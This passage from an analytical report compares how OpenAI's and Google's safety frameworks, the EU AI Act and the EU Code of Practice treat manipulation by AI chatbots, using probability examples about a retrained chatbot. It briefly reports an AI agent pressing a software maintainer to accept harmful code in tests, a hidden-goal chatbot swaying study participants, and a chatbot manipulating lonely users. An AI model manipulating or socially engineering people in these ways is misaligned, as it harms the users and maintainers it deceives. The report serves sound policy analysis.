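The decision drew immediate criticism. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also objects that persuasion isn't even one of the framework's *research categories*, which cover risks that OpenAI doesn't yet track but wants to understand better. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that one critic called the change a mistake, while an anonymous researcher defended it.

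The framework still covers some manipulation. One of its research categories, *long-range autonomy* (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), includes "successful social engineering attacks", in which someone tricks people into giving access or help. The agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code during AISI's tests (section 6) was attempting something of this kind. Keeping lonely users talking isn't an attack of this kind, so the tenfold increase in the example wouldn't move the chatbot towards any OpenAI threshold.

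For the risks it tracks, OpenAI combines test scores with what it calls holistic judgement of all the evidence, but it doesn't convert the result into a probability. If it tracked persuasion again under the same procedure, it would therefore get a capability level, as Google does.

OpenAI may revisit the decision. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, but the reported reason was the cyber capability of its Astra model. OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which now covers part of the persuasion problem. The October 2026 version lists human agency among its five core values and expects models to help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI said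 that its current models don't fully live up to it yet. Such a rule directly targets *p*, but outsiders can't tell how well it works unless OpenAI publishes how often its models break it.

### "Reasonably likely" harm in EU law

The EU's AI Act focuses on what happens to people. The ban on manipulative techniques has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it takes effect only if four conditions hold together:

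- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially or have that effect, so that people make decisions they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The law sets no percentage for "reasonably likely", so regulators must use judgement, and the result may depend on whether they consider the risk to one user or across all users. If the retrained chatbot manipulates 22% of its users and one in 1,000 of those suffers significant harm, the yearly risk to a given user is about 0.02%, which few people would call likely. But among ten million users, about 2,200 would suffer significant harm, so harm to at least one user is practically certain. The condition mentions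 harm to a person, to another person or to a group, so a regulator could consider the risk across all users.

Causation is another statistical problem. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that there has to be a plausible or reasonably likely causal link. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 46% of opponents changed sides after talking to the hidden-goal chatbot, but many would have done so after reading the cards instead. The experiment implies only that, for a given person who changed sides, the probability that the chatbot rather than the cards made the difference was between about 30% and 100%. The range is this wide because no one can observe what the same person would have done in the other condition.

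That may be enough to make a link plausible, but it would not satisfy a court that wanted proof that the chatbot probably changed a particular person's decision. Regulators could much more easily show that a system increased the number of bad decisions across a large group, if the company's records let them compare its users with similar people who used a different version.

The Act is more likely to apply to the retrained chatbot than either company's threshold is. It covers techniques that a system learned without anyone intending it (section 1), and a tenfold increase in attempts makes significant harm more likely even if the chatbot's skill stays the same. But a regulator has to find out about the increase first. According to Privacy World, the Commission's guidance treats dark patterns as examples of manipulative techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. Any inspector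 can see a dark pattern such as a hard-to-find cancel button, but a chatbot's behaviour towards one user in 50 may be visible only in the company's logs.

### A likelihood without a method

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code linked to the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a probability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must analyse how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it and repeat the process until it is.

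A company that took this literally would need something like the chain at the start of this section. It could start with an attempt rate from tests, adjust it for the automated judge's errors, and combine it with experiments on people and its own usage records. For the retrained chatbot, the estimated likelihood should rise sharply. But a company could also just ask a few experts whether manipulation seems likely, and an outsider who saw only the verdict couldn't tell how much evidence supported it. Two companies with identical systems might also reach different verdicts because one considers harm to a single user and the other considers harm across a country.

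The table compares the four approaches.

| Rules | What they require for manipulation | Would a tenfold rise in attempts, with no gain in skill, change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | A capability level, followed by a judgement of the remaining risk if a model reaches it | Not directly |
| OpenAI's framework | No threshold since April 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act | A judgement that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely | Possibly, if regulators learn of it |
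| EU Code of Practice | An assessment of likelihood and severity | Yes, if the company measures attempts |

Better data could make the Code's assessments more like real estimates. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting at which the Commission's AI Office discussed using data on how models behave in real use, in addition to tests before release. For manipulation, the most useful data would be records of the same users over many conversations. Unlike single conversations, these would show whether manipulation attempts are concentrated on a few people or spread evenly. The difference between 5% and 22% in the worked example depends on this.
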